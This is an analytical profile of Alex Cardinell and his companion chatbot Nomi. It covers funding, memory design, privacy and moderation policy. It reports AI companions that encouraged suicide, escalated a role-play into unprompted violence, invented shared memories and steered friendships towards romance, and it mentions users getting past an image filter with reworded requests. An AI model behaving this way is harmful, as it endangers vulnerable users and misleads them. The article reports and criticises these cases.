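# Alex Cardinell, founder and chief executive of Glimpse AI and Nomi

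## Cardinell's career and the growth of Nomi

Alex Cardinell is an American software entrepreneur and the founder and chief executive of Glimpse AI, a small company in Baltimore. The company makes Nomi, an app in which adults hold long-running conversations with AI characters they design. Nomi is a companion chatbot, meaning one built to act as a friend, partner or mentor over a long relationship. In *AI girlfriends and boyfriends are making their mark amid artificial intelligence boom*, Hadero (2024) contrasts general-purpose chatbots, which answer questions and even do homework, with companion bots, which developers program to form relationships with users.

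Both run on a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies by predicting what comes next. They differ in the software built around the model. A new Nomi user picks a name, a gender and some personality traits for a character, which the company calls "a Nomi", and decides whether it will be a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. The app gives the character a photorealistic face. The user can then exchange texts, voice messages and pictures with it, one-on-one or in a group chat with other Nomis. The app also stores facts from these chats and retrieves them in later ones. This long-term memory is its main selling point.

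The business goes by several names. The seller on Nomi's App Store page is AI Glimpse Inc, older material uses Glimpse.ai, and journalists often call the company Nomi AI.

### Earlier companies

The fullest account of Cardinell's early life is a profile in The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. He grew up in Bel Air and then Towson, Maryland, and built websites and computer games from childhood. In middle school he became absorbed in *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book in which the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil described his vision of AI. He graduated from the Friends School of Baltimore in 2010, went to Carnegie Mellon University, and dropped out to found technology companies, which the profile does not name.

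Before Nomi, Cardinell's company, Glimpse.ai, had two main projects, Article Forge and WordAi. Article Forge produced a whole article from a keyword, and WordAi reworded existing text. The technology journalist John Koetsier named both when he introduced Cardinell as the company's chief executive in an interview, *When AI creates*. The interview dates from the autumn of 2022, since Apple had just released the iPhone 14 Pro. *Article Forge Reviews & Product Details*, on the software review site G2, also lists Article Forge as a Glimpse.ai product. Cardinell said there were 4,000 customers, but he is the only source for that figure.

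Cardinell told Koetsier that Article Forge got a writer "90% to 95% of the way there", but a person still had to proofread the text and check some facts. Language models had become good at sounding human and persuasive, he said, but often got facts wrong. His company had therefore built what he called a knowledge search engine, which gave the model relevant information as it wrote. Koetsier tried Article Forge on the new iPhone and got about 500 words with many up-to-date details. The result also included a statement that Apple had released the phone and, a paragraph later, a prediction that its price would probably go up.

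Nomi, like that work, requires the company to find the right stored information and give it to a language model before the model writes. For Nomi, the information is about the user's life rather than phones or airlines.

Koetsier also asked whether an AI writer with its own personality and backstory might one day attract followers. Cardinell cited LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers had believed to be sentient. He said two researchers from that project had since left to start a company "centered around creating personas that you could chat with". The description fits Character.AI, later Nomi's largest rival. Cardinell expected prototypes of such personas within six to twelve months, and his own appeared in about that time.

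### Launch, funding and prices

The Banner dates Nomi's founding to 2023. In *Meet Kevin's A.I. Friends*, a May 2024 episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, co-host Kevin Roose said Nomi had been around for about a year, which points to the spring. Roose had spent a month talking to 18 AI characters on six apps, including Nomi. The parent company is older. It already had paying customers when Koetsier spoke to Cardinell, and *Glimpse.ai*, an entry by the data broker ZoomInfo, gives its founding year as 2020. Explaining his move from marketing copy to companions, Cardinell told The Banner that suicides in his extended family had made him think about how AI could improve mental health.

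Nomi's starting capital came from "a past exit", meaning the sale of an earlier company, according to TechCrunch's *Nomi's companion chatbots will now remember things* (about autumn 2024). TechCrunch did not name the company sold, its buyer or the price. The sale may or may not have involved Article Forge or WordAi, both of which Glimpse still ran in late 2022. After that initial funding, Nomi's money has come from users who pay for premium features.

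The claim that the company has taken no venture capital also comes from Cardinell. Other journalists describe it as self-funded, but none of them produced financial accounts, which a private American company does not have to publish. The claim has at least been consistent. ZoomInfo carries a mission text for Glimpse.ai that describes a dream of a utopia brought about by AI "without selling your soul to venture capitalists" and calls the company a blueprint for getting there with no outside investment.

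Nomi's prices range from a free basic plan to $99 a year for a plan with voice calls, according to The Banner. Digital Trends' *Nomi is one of the most unsettling (and amazing) apps* put the annual price at $100. Cardinell told Hard Fork that the company shows no advertising and is "entirely subscription based", though some subscribers also buy extras. One App Store reviewer described a subscription that covered ten Nomis and 40 picture credits a day, with extra characters sold separately.

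The company has seven full-time employees, who often work remotely, according to The Banner. When the paper's reporters visited the waterfront office in Fells Point, they found it empty, with the lights off and no sign. ZoomInfo estimates the staff at between 11 and 50 and yearly revenue at under $5 million. Such estimates are rough, and the staff range is above The Banner's count. If the revenue figure is about right, Nomi has at most about 50,000 subscribers at $99 a year.

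A firm of that size could hardly afford to train a modern language model from scratch. Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024) describes Nomi's model as an in-house one based on several open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Cardinell described it to Digital Trends as "an in-house model that we have trained on our own data" and kept the rest secret. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company can train an open-source model further on its own data. Roose told his listeners that many companion companies start with models such as Meta's and adjust them for certain types of conversation or for fewer filters.

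### How many people use Nomi

Four published figures for the size of Nomi's following disagree. Roose gave one on Hard Fork. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review that drew on a market intelligence firm's data, gives another. The company supplied the other two, one in a recruitment profile, *Nomi.ai careers*, and one to The Banner. The Banner's article cites a Pew Research Center survey of teenagers published in December 2025.

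| Date | Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Hundreds of thousands" | Users | Roose, on Hard Fork, with no source given |
| February 2025 | 120,000 | Downloads | Market intelligence firm, in Guo |
| Undated | "Hundreds of thousands" | Users | The company, in *Nomi.ai careers* |
| December 2025 or later | More than 1 million | Users who have tried Nomi | The company, in The Banner |

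The first two rows probably differ because they count different things. Growth cannot explain the gap, since the lower number is the later one. A download is an installation from an app store, but Roose noted that the companion apps he tried also have desktop versions, and somebody who signs up for Nomi on a computer becomes a user without downloading it. A count of users may also include every account that was opened once and abandoned. The figure of one million is looser still, since it covers everybody who has ever tried the app. It is also the most recent figure, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

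None of the four figures measures how many people use Nomi in a given month or how many pay for it. The download figure is the most useful because Guo gave a comparable one for Character.AI, which had 51 million downloads, about 425 times as many.

Estimates of the time people spend on the app differ as well. When Casey Newton, Roose's co-host, asked how long an average active user spends with the product, Cardinell said he had no exact number, "but multiple hours per day for sure". Nine months later Guo reported an average of 41 minutes a day. Both could be true if Cardinell had only the devoted users in mind. If a third of users spent two hours a day on the app and the rest almost none, the average would be about 40 minutes. But his figure was a guess by his own account, and the lower one is the better guide to an ordinary user.

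Cardinell is also the only source on who the users are. He told Hard Fork that there is no typical one. Men outnumber women by about 60 to 40, he said, and ages are spread almost evenly where he would have expected a cluster around 25. He sorted users into rough groups:

- people exploring something they have told nobody, such as a man realising that he may be gay;
- carers whose friends have heard enough about the illness at home;
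- older people who are divorced, widowed or seriously ill;
- people who want escapism and use the app much as others use Netflix.

Most users choose the romantic setting. Cardinell played this down somewhat, saying that a romantic partner is also a friend and a confidant.

Much of this knowledge seems to come from talking to customers. Cardinell told Axios that he had spoken with more than 10,000 users by May 2026 (*AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, 2026). That averages about nine people a day over the three years since the launch, so the number must include many short exchanges online. The group is also skewed, because people who seek out an app's founder to talk about it are mostly those the app has affected strongly. Users who got bored and left after a week are unlikely to be among them.

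### Nomi, Replika and Character.AI

Replika is the rival closest to Nomi in purpose. On both apps, users create a companion and keep it, sometimes for years. Sara Megan Kay, whom Axios interviewed in 2024 and 2026, has had the same AI husband, Jack, since 2021. Character.AI also offers companionship and role-play, but its bots include characters from fiction, and it has attracted younger users. Newton said in 2024 that, by the company's count, three and a half million people a day were using its bots, and that many of them were young. Nomi is for adults only, though it relies on users to be honest about their age.

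The other two are much larger than Nomi. Both report tens of millions of users, according to The Banner, and Character.AI was once valued at more than $1 billion. Nomi has seven employees and the proceeds of one earlier sale.

Nomi differs most clearly from other companion apps in its approach to sexual content. It permits erotic roleplay, or sexual conversation in character between a user and a chatbot, which Roose noted that some other companion apps explicitly prohibit. Digital Trends found that Nomi allows explicit conversation but blocks users from generating graphic images, although some have got around the block with carefully worded requests. Cardinell justifies allowing sexual conversation on the general principle that a company should not tell people how to talk to their companions.

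Replika also allowed erotic roleplay until 2023, when it withdrew the feature, possibly under pressure from Italian regulators, TechCrunch reported. The withdrawal became the industry's cautionary tale. Some users believed they were in a relationship with their chatbot, often with no other romantic or sexual outlet, and its sudden refusal "felt like the ultimate rejection" to them.

Cardinell told TechCrunch that people who grow attached to a companion need to trust that its maker will not alter it overnight. He attributed abrupt changes to companies limiting their losses or covering themselves "because the VC got spooked". In his view, a company funded by its users' payments has no such investor to calm, so it can put the relationship first.

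This argument has some merit, because investors in a companion company care about their reputation and a possible sale or public offering, and sexual chatbots help with neither. A founder who owns the business can ignore that kind of pressure. But the Replika case is a poor illustration, since the pressure that TechCrunch mentioned came from a government. Regulators, app stores and payment firms can all act against a self-funded company. Roose pointed out to Cardinell that Apple will not carry an app that is explicitly about adult entertainment, and that payment processors may cut off a company they think has gone too far. A firm with seven employees and no outside money is probably less able to resist such pressure than a rich one. Companions can also change for purely technical reasons, because each new version of the underlying model may alter how a character talks, and Nomi's developers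 keep improving theirs.

Independence from investors also has a drawback. An investor who is alarmed by a product may or may not be right, but a company without investors has one fewer party that can insist on caution. Users have only Cardinell's assurance that he will use his independence well.

Character.AI, a much larger company, has since faced lawsuits and declared bankruptcy. Guo described a wrongful-death suit over a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after forming a close relationship with one of its chatbots. In January 2026, according to Axios, the company settled several suits from families whose children had died by suicide or been harmed in other ways after using the app. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) that the company announced its bankruptcy on October 12. In *We Investigated Character.AI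 and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Dupré (2026) wrote that this would not have surprised anyone who had followed the company for a while.

Character.AI's users' companions then became part of the assets for sale. In November 2026, 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3 percent of its former valuation, subject to court approval. Under the terms in Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the service will keep running and users' data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

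Self-funding does not remove the risk that Nomi will change owners. Cardinell could keep a promise not to change users' companions only while Nomi is solvent and he controls it. He has sold a company before, and he says that sale paid for Nomi.

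## How Nomi's long-term memory is said to work

Glimpse AI's slogan for Nomi describes it as an "AI companion with a memory and a soul", Digital Trends reported. On Nomi's App Store page, the company calls it the "*only* AI with human-level long term memory".

The company does not define "human-level" there. People forget most of what they hear, so an app that kept every message would already store more than they do. But people can usually tell which facts matter at the moment and which are out of date, and that is much harder for software.

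### Why a chatbot needs added memory

A language model receives text, predicts a reply and keeps nothing from the conversation. *Short-Term Memory*, a lesson for software developers from the database company Neo4j, describes each new prompt as reaching the model "cold".

The simplest remedy is to resend the earlier messages with each new one. This works for a short chat, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A user and a Nomi who exchange 4,000 words a day produce nearly 1.5 million words in a year. Even if a model could accept all of that, sending it with every message would be slow and expensive, and models tend to miss details in very long inputs. Developers therefore store the old material separately, and the app adds a few relevant pieces to the prompt before the model replies.

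One common way to pick them uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes them as shorthand "fun facts" from earlier chats that a chatbot can test for relevance mathematically. If *q* is the list for the user's new message and *m* the list for a stored memory, a usual measure of relevance is

similarity = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

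The result is close to 1 when the two passages are about the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The app then gives the model the memories with the highest scores. Cardinell's public descriptions of Nomi aren't detailed enough to show whether it works this way.

### The introspection step

Cardinell gave his fullest account to TechCrunch in 2024. He said that "Nomis remember everything" and that much of the difficulty is deciding which memories they should use. He compared this to human working memory, since people in conversation have some way of "picking and choosing" what to consider from everything they remember. Nomi does this with an "explicit introspection step" before the reply, which is meant to give the Nomi the full context.

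TechCrunch gave the example of a user who tells their Nomi about a rough day at work. The Nomi might recall that the user does not get along with a certain teammate and ask whether that is the reason. It could then remind the user how they had handled such conflicts before and offer advice that is more practical than general sympathy.

This is hard because the user has mentioned neither the teammate nor a conflict. A search for memories similar to "I had a rough day at work" would probably turn up other rough days. To find the teammate, the system has to infer what might have caused this one and look for evidence of it. It then needs another search for quarrels that ended well. An extra step before the reply gives the model a chance to do this. Cardinell explained the purpose of the step but not how it works, so this is only one plausible way to build it.

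The same example shows how a good memory can mislead. The teammate may have since left the company, or the user may have had a rough day for a different reason. A Nomi that brings up the old quarrel would then be steering the user towards a grievance unrelated to the day's trouble.

Cardinell contrasted his approach with that of OpenAI, which had just released o1, a model that takes extra time to reason before it answers. He said OpenAI's method was "chain of thought", while Nomi's was "much more like chain of introspection, or chain of memory". In a chain of thought, a model breaks a problem such as a mathematical question into smaller steps and works through them. In Cardinell's version, the model uses the intermediate steps to consider what the user has said before and what they might be feeling now. Both methods use more computation on each reply. Developers can train a model on mathematical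 problems by checking whether its answers are right, but there is no such check for the best reply to someone who has had a bad day, so a companion company has to rely largely on what its users seem to like.

The contrast with OpenAI has since faded. ChatGPT now has a memory system that summarizes what it has stored about a user, who can correct or dismiss details. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported that other makers of companion apps have also added memories that carry over between conversations. Nomi's memory may still be better than its rivals', but the feature is no longer unusual.

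### Mind Map and other changes

In 2025 the company added a feature called Mind Map. Nerdbot (2025), a pop-culture and technology site, described it as a layer above the existing memory systems, not a replacement for them. It uses long-term memories to write overviews of topics and link topics to each other. In the example from the company's release post, a user mentions a grandfather's career at NASA in one chat and one of their own interests in another, and Mind Map connects the two.

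A store of separate facts is enough to answer "Where did my grandfather work?" but is poor for questions that depend on dozens of small remarks made over a year. A summary written in advance brings those remarks together, but the software may summarise them wrongly or connect unrelated things, and later replies will then build on the mistake.

One App Store reviewer wrote that mind mapping lets users edit their Nomis' memories. A later version, Mind Map 2.0, shows how a Nomi's memories and concepts connect, according to the software directory FindAIList. Users can also write facts about the character or the relationship themselves in Nomi's Shared Notes.

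The underlying model changes too. When DreamGen, which makes a competing product, tried Nomi, it found two versions available, the stable Solstice and the older Mosaic. Changing the model can alter how well a Nomi uses its memories even when the stored facts stay the same.

### The in-house model and its training data

TechCrunch wrote that Nomi had built its language model in-house. Cardinell made a more careful claim to Digital Trends, describing an in-house model trained on "our own data" and keeping the rest secret.

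Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later obtained more detail. In October 2025 it required Glimpse AI and three other companies to answer questions about their companion services for July to September of that year. The answers appear in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Nomi's models fell into three groups:

| Type of model | Share of Nomi's models | Meaning |
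|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | About 17% | A company develops and trains it for its own use |
| Commercial baseline | About 67% | Another company released it, and it is unmodified |
| Community fine-tuned | About 17% | Members of an open platform adapted it and shared it |

These shares fit six models: one proprietary, four commercial and one from the community. The count includes models for pictures and video and doesn't reflect how often the app uses each one, so the proprietary model could produce nearly all the conversation even though most of the models come from outside.

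But Glimpse AI built even that model on one that somebody else had pretrained, which means taught language from very large amounts of text. The company told eSafety that "we do not do any initial training (pretraining)". It fine-tunes the model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. Cardinell's statement to Digital Trends is therefore true of the fine-tuning, while TechCrunch's version overstates what the company did. Fine-tuning has a large effect on how a companion talks, so a firm of seven people can still do valuable work this way.

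The regulator's findings also help explain the phrase "our own data". Glimpse AI reported that it used users' chat histories, individually and collectively, to improve replies and fine-tune future models, but that it did not train on images. By mid-2025 at the latest, then, the data that set Nomi's model apart included its customers' conversations.

eSafety ran no technical tests to check these answers, though it expects companies to answer truthfully. They are still better evidence than an interview or an advertisement, because a regulator asked specific questions and the company had little to gain from admitting that it does no pretraining.

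### How well the memory works

Company material can show which memory features Nomi has and what they are for, but not how often a Nomi recalls the right fact, how often it invents one, or whether it does better than a rival app. To measure that, outsiders would have to give several apps the same facts, wait for months, and count both the errors and the successes.

On Hard Fork in May 2024, Cardinell called Nomi's memory incredible and better than that of nearly any other AI, though he said he was obviously biased. He added, "There's still gaps in it", and said a gap is often "very immersion breaking". The introspection step he described to TechCrunch some months later may have closed some of the gaps.

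The Digital Trends reviewer's first Nomi, a woman with an interest in Greek mythology, "often forgot her gender", and other users' Nomis had also changed gender mid-conversation. A user chooses the character's gender at the start, so the app should not have to search months of chats for it. Either the app sometimes left the gender out of the prompt, or the prompt included it and the model contradicted it, in which case better storage and selection would not have helped.

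AI companions can invent memories as well as forget them. Kevin Roose said on Hard Fork that his companions sometimes made up events he had supposedly shared with them, such as a trip to the Burning Man festival. He did not say which of the six apps were responsible. An invented memory may do more harm on an app with a reputation for remembering, because the user has more reason to believe it.

One of the published comparisons, by AI Companion Blog, includes scores. Its tester told several apps the same kinds of personal facts, such as the tester's job, and later asked about them without hints. Nomi scored 12 out of 12 after a day and 11 after a month. Replika scored 11 and then 9, and Kindroid, another companion app, scored 11 and then 8.

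These results weakly favour Nomi. After a month, Nomi had missed one fact and Replika three. If the two apps were equally good, Nomi would have at most one of those four misses about 30 percent of the time by chance. For Nomi and Kindroid, the figure is about 16 percent. The blog is also nearly anonymous, and nobody can check its conversations. A direct question about the user's job is an easier test than TechCrunch's example, in which the Nomi has to recall the difficult teammate unprompted.

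Cave's *AI Companions That Remember You* (2026) ranks Nomi and Kindroid first for automatic recall. Cave makes a rival app, so it has no obvious reason to favor them. Cave found that Replika and Character.AI remember selectively and that neither keeps a complete record that users can browse. Replika users can read and change some entries, but they can't access a deeper layer that learns from their history.

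Other reviews are less useful. Nerdbot's reviewer praised Mind Map after using Nomi briefly and adding some entries by hand, and DreamGen's test lasted about three hours. Neither was long enough to test a memory that is supposed to last for months. Some App Store reviewers have used Nomi for that long, and one wrote that Nomis remember things from months ago, but people who are happy with an app are more likely to stay and recommend it.

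*Nomi AI Review*, from the review blog RoboRhythms, describes a companion that remembers what users told it weeks earlier. About a month later, the blog's *Nomi AI Memory and Math Broken on Latest Build* (2026) reported that long-standing subscribers were complaining of ignored Shared Notes and contradictory ages, and that some were cancelling. The blog also alleges that Nomi's support staff spent months in 2025 blaming users for memory failures, until the company acknowledged the faults when it released a test version called Solstice 2. These claims are unverified, and the blog is a weak source. Still, Nomi's memory may well have been good one month and worse the next, and a review of one version is a poor guide to another.

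### The privacy of stored chats

A companion that remembers a user's illness, marriage or childhood abuse must store that information. Roose asked Cardinell on Hard Fork whether such data might be used to train a model or obtained by hackers, and what guarantees he could give.

Cardinell accepted that "the data is there in some way", because users do not want a Nomi to forget what they have told it. He said the company tries to save as little about users as possible. They give only a first name, many choose a pseudonym, and those who sign up through Apple can hide their email address. He said the company has no interest in tracking users and that keeping messages private is "existentially important" to both the company and its users.

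His answer left out the part about training, and the company later told eSafety that it trained on users' chats. The sign-up process also asks for more than a first name, as users provide their name, age and gender, according to eSafety's guide *Nomi.AI*. The privacy label on Nomi's App Store page lists contact details and user content among the data the company may collect and link to a user's identity.

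A pseudonym offers limited protection. Somebody who has talked to a Nomi for a year has probably mentioned a job, a town, a partner's name and a medical history, which together identify a person about as well as a surname. Long-term memory increases the risk because it gathers scattered remarks into a summary that an intruder could read in minutes, when reading a year of chats would take days.

Cardinell reasonably argues that a subscription company would lose customers if their messages leaked. But users cannot see who has access to their chats. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on Seewa AI, a companion site that a developer in Paris built in three weeks. Users were told that their conversations were encrypted and would stay between them and their companions, but the developer could read every one, and users had no way to tell. There is no evidence of anything similar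 at Nomi, but its users would need an outside audit to know that Cardinell's privacy promise is true.

IAPP warns that personal information stored as embeddings can end up deep in a system, where it is hard to delete. Fine-tuning makes deletion even harder. A user who edits a memory in Mind Map can change what a Nomi brings up later, but the edit does not undo any training that has already used the original chat.

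## What Cardinell says about moderation and attachment

Roose and Newton raised privacy and several other objections with Cardinell on Hard Fork on May 10, 2024. The interview is still his fullest public account of how a companion chatbot should behave. Its public transcripts are machine-made and often write Nomi as "Naomi", so individual words in the quotations may be slightly wrong. He later discussed the same subjects with TechCrunch, Digital Trends, The Banner and Axios.

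### The case against banned topics

Roose asked why Nomi allows erotic roleplay when other companies forbid it. Cardinell answered that one user had told nobody about being abused as a child until they told their Nomi. In his view, companies that ban romance or erotic roleplay end up interrupting conversations like this one, and the user learns halfway through that they are not allowed to discuss the subject.

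A crude filter that blocks every message mentioning both a child and a sexual act would stop a survivor's memory along with an abuser's fantasy, because the words are much the same. But a company could prevent its chatbot from acting out sexual scenes and still let it respond to a survivor, since a modern language model can usually tell an account of abuse from a request for a story. So although the example is a good argument against lists of forbidden words, it is a weak argument for allowing erotic roleplay.

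When Roose asked what limits he sets, Cardinell said that Nomi is not meant to be an erotic app, and that users can discuss or role-play whatever is on their minds. He said the company tries to give Nomis "a moral code" so that they direct users in a generally good way. He preferred this to a list of banned things and said the company trusts the AI to make the right decision in each situation. He declined to name the subjects a Nomi should steer away from, saying they were obvious.

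A moral code of this kind is a tendency in the model's replies, which developers can produce through fine-tuning or prompt instructions. A ban usually relies on separate software that checks each message against fixed rules. The trained tendency works better when context matters, but a fixed rule is easier to inspect and test. Cardinell has not published Nomi's moral code, so when a Nomi goes along with something disturbing, outsiders can't tell whether it is a fault or company policy.

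Cardinell told Digital Trends that conversations with Nomis should be "uncensored". He argued that the company does not enter users' bedrooms to tell them how to treat a human partner, so it should not impose its "own subjective moral opinions" on their private exchanges with an AI.

The comparison leaves out the fact that the company made one of the two parties. A human partner has wishes and can refuse, whereas Glimpse AI's training largely determines what a Nomi will go along with. A Nomi's moral code also consists of the company's moral opinions, which training brings into every conversation. Cardinell's two statements are compatible only if "uncensored" means that no filter blocks the user, a narrower meaning than the word suggests.

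The Digital Trends reviewer, Nadeem Sarwar, saw the moral code fail when he began an innocent role-play and typed "go on" about a dozen times. By the end, his Nomi was stabbing another character. When he objected, it apologised and went back to asking about his day. Another user reported that a Nomi had tried, unprompted, to choke herself during erotic role-play. Cardinell's defence of users' freedom does not cover these cases, because neither user had asked for violence.

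The policy seems to have changed little since 2024. At least a year and a half after the Hard Fork interview, The Banner reported that some users had described Nomis discussing sexual violence, child abuse and other crimes. It added that the company programs Nomis to steer such conversations towards safer topics without breaking character.

### The exchange on self-harm

Newton asked what happens when a user tells a Nomi about thoughts of self-harm. Cardinell said the company trusts the Nomi to read the situation. He said its memory helps, because earlier chats may show whether the cause is stress at work or a mental health problem, and that users do not want a scripted response. Roose asked whether that ruled out a sudden suggestion to call a suicide helpline. Cardinell said a Nomi could suggest one if it did so in character, but that otherwise the user would recognise "corporate speak".

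Newton found it "kind of absurd" to put staying in character first, and said this was a clear case for the company to step in with resources. Cardinell replied that people who confide in a Nomi want a friend to talk to them as a friend, who should sometimes pass on a phone number and sometimes hug them and say it will be all right. He said he had known many such moments himself. Newton objected that Cardinell was a human being, and that a person can notice when somebody is starting to make a plan and respond more forcefully, which an AI is in no position to do.

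Newton's objection concerns both noticing the danger and acting on it. Cardinell has a partial answer on noticing, because an app that stores months of chats could in principle compare this week's messages with last month's, and it may hold things the user has told nobody else. But later in the interview Cardinell said companions still had to get much better at reading the subtext of a message. A short reply, he said, may mean that something is wrong or only that the user writes short replies. Newton had exposed the same weakness earlier in the episode, when one of Roose's companions took his sarcastic remarks at face value. That companion came from Kindroid, so the test is weak evidence about Nomi.

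Cardinell had no answer on how a Nomi could take action, as a friend can by phoning a relative or sitting with the person until morning. A Nomi cannot even give the hug in his own example, and a few minutes later he told the hosts that nothing will replace physical touch.

Cardinell conceded that there was "a good argument" for listing help resources in a notice outside the Nomi's response, so that the Nomi could stay in character. He did not say that Nomi had such a notice or would get one.

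Cardinell's point about tone still holds after the concession. Someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take a sudden switch to standard text as a rejection, and a separate notice avoids that. His objection to banning topics also holds, because a notice doesn't forbid any topic.

Cardinell relies on the Nomi's judgment, but that judgment should not decide when the notice appears. The notice adds protection only if the decision to show it is independent of the model that writes the reply. If the model misreads a serious message as a joke, it will leave out the helpline number, and a notice that depends on the same reading will also fail to appear. The company therefore needs a separate detector, with a threshold that people have set in advance. This amounts to a fixed rule about a particular topic, though a much milder one than a ban. The detector would make mistakes too, for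 instance by reacting to a sad story. But an unnecessary notice would briefly irritate a user, while a missed one could lead to a death, so the company should accept many false alarms.

A notice with a helpline number would also do little if the Nomi beneath it agreed that life is not worth living. To prevent such replies, the company would have to check or block what the Nomi writes, and Cardinell did not concede this. In early 2025, MIT Technology Review reported on Nomis that had encouraged suicide. Cardinell did not respond to the magazine's detailed questions about what action, if any, the company had taken, according to ISPR's *Company creates AI chatbot that encourages suicide* (2025), which reprints the article.

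He had made a better case for a warm reply in his autumn 2024 interview with TechCrunch. He said that some people probably download Nomi at one of the lowest points of their lives, and that the last thing he wants is to reject them. In his view, feeling heard gets a person to open up and reconsider. He did not want Nomi to replace mental health care, but hoped it would push people to seek it. Users had told him that a Nomi got them through a moment when they wanted to harm themselves, or persuaded them to see a therapist.

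This gives the friendly reply a purpose beyond comfort. It also strengthens the case for the notice, because someone a Nomi has persuaded to seek help needs to know where to find it. On Hard Fork a few months earlier, Cardinell was more relaxed about AI taking over the professional's role, saying that people might one day have AI therapists, which would probably be good because an AI is always fully present.

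### Whether companions replace people

Roose said that about half the people he had told about his AI friends thought the idea was cool and half were pretty horrified. One common objection was that people should not attribute human qualities to a program that predicts the next word and feels nothing. Cardinell replied that humans are "nothing more than brains that are run by neurons" and that what counts is what the AI can do for its user. He asked why it matters whether a human or an AI is on the other end if it helps.

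For simple reassurance, it may not matter much that the companion is an AI. Roose felt nervous before a talk, texted some of his AI friends from backstage and felt better, although he knew what they were and found their advice generic. Friendship is a harder case because it is normally mutual. When TechCrunch's reporter asked a Nomi called Vanessa how she was, she always said things were fine. Asked whether anything was bothering her, she turned the conversation back to the reporter.

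Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira argue in *Tool or Companion?* (2026) that treating conversational AI as a social entity is misleading and may put vulnerable people at risk. They blame design choices that evoke personality and warmth, which are the qualities Nomi sells.

Roose also raised the fear that AI friends will draw people away from human ones. Cardinell said that this is "almost never the case", and that users nearly always have a gap in their lives where there is no one. Some of the users he described earlier in the interview fit that account. Carers may have plenty of friends but suffer from what he called "empathy fatigue", and a man with stage-four cancer may need more support than the people around him can give every day. The many users who told him they cancelled Netflix after downloading Nomi may have replaced television rather than friends. Cardinell expected that people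 with an AI companion would still want to tell their human friends about it.

This reflects a view of loneliness that he has repeated since. He told Hard Fork that people treat loneliness as black and white, as if a person were either a lonely outcast or not lonely at all. He told The Banner that "everyone has some area of loneliness", and that AI cannot fully end it but can change it a great deal. This view helps explain users who don't fit the stereotype of the lonely outcast. The Banner interviewed one, a married university administrator in Illinois with two children and about 25 Nomis. His friends had drifted away to raise families, and his Nomis will discuss economic theory with him. He also believes that having an AI girlfriend improves his marriage. His wife agreed that the marriage was strong but was "reluctant to give Nomi credit for that".

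The weakness in the argument is the assumption that the gap is permanent. The discomfort of loneliness pushes people to seek company, and a companion that relieves it may weaken that push. Neither Cardinell nor his users can know what friendships would otherwise have formed. The Banner also cites a widower in his sixties who told CNBC that he had found companionship with his Nomi after his wife's death and did not want to date another human. He might have stayed single anyway out of loyalty to his wife, or the Nomi may have made it easier to stay single.

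Newton objected that people who spend hours with a companion that never contradicts or teases them may come to expect the same from everybody else, especially if they are young. Jessica Stansbury, a psychologist who directs the University of Baltimore's AI center and tried Nomi for The Banner, had a similar worry about human partners, asking, "How does someone compete with that?"

Cardinell told Newton that he saw the reverse. Many users had told him that a Nomi made them realise they were worthy of love. One, who was depressed and in a loveless marriage, had posted on Reddit that a Nomi's support had led them to change their diet and start exercising again. They lost about 30 pounds in roughly three months. These accounts may be true, but they do not answer Newton, because a person can gain self-respect and lose patience with other people at the same time.

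Cardinell also chooses which stories to tell, and a company official introduced The Banner to the administrator in Illinois. If Nomi had transformed the lives of 1 percent of the 10,000 users Cardinell says he has spoken with, he would have 100 moving stories, even if the other 99 percent were no better off or slightly worse. And if many people join at a low point, as he told TechCrunch, some would have felt better a few months later without the app. To measure Nomi's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who did not use it.

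Outside research gives a more mixed picture than Cardinell's stories do. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite some evidence that conversational AI improves mood and reduces loneliness in the short term. They also cite reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm among people with and without a clinical diagnosis. Axios reported on a British and American survey by Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, which found that nearly 80 percent of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10 percent of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, the highest rate of any group. The survey supports Cardinell's view that most people who try a companion do not become deeply attached, but people who pay for a romantic partner on Nomi are probably more likely than most to do so.

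On young people, Cardinell replied that Nomi is "strictly an 18 plus app", though he thought many lonely 18-year-olds would benefit from it. The limit depends on users being honest about their age, and it excludes some of the people his argument fits best. Newton had said earlier in the episode that when he was 15 and terrified of coming out, a bot he could ask a few questions might have been very useful. An age limit also doesn't protect adults. Kimberly Russell, a lawyer who works on AI harms, told Axios that adults too are becoming dependent on companion apps and getting responses that fail them in a crisis.

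### Why companions drift towards romance

Roose asked Cardinell why some of his companions, on more than one app, had sent him love poems even after he told them they were only friends. Roose said one cynical theory was that companies steer users towards romance to keep them engaged and sell premium features.

Cardinell explained unprompted romance from companions as a side effect of training. He said a design decision has second-order, third-order and fourth-order effects beyond its intended result. Developers do not want a companion to reject a user's romantic advances, he said, and they want the user to feel loved and the companion to be open to any subject. If training takes these traits far enough, the model may become inclined towards romance and start it unprompted. He thought the cause in Nomi was probably a mixture of such traits, which he considered good to encourage.

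This is plausible, because a model rewarded in training for welcoming advances, and seldom for keeping a friendship friendly, may learn that romance is nearly always welcome. Another likely cause, which he did not mention, is the mix of chats used in training. Most Nomi users choose the romantic setting, and the company has since told Australia's regulator that it fine-tunes its models on users' chats. If it uses those chats in their usual proportions, its models train on far more romance than friendship.

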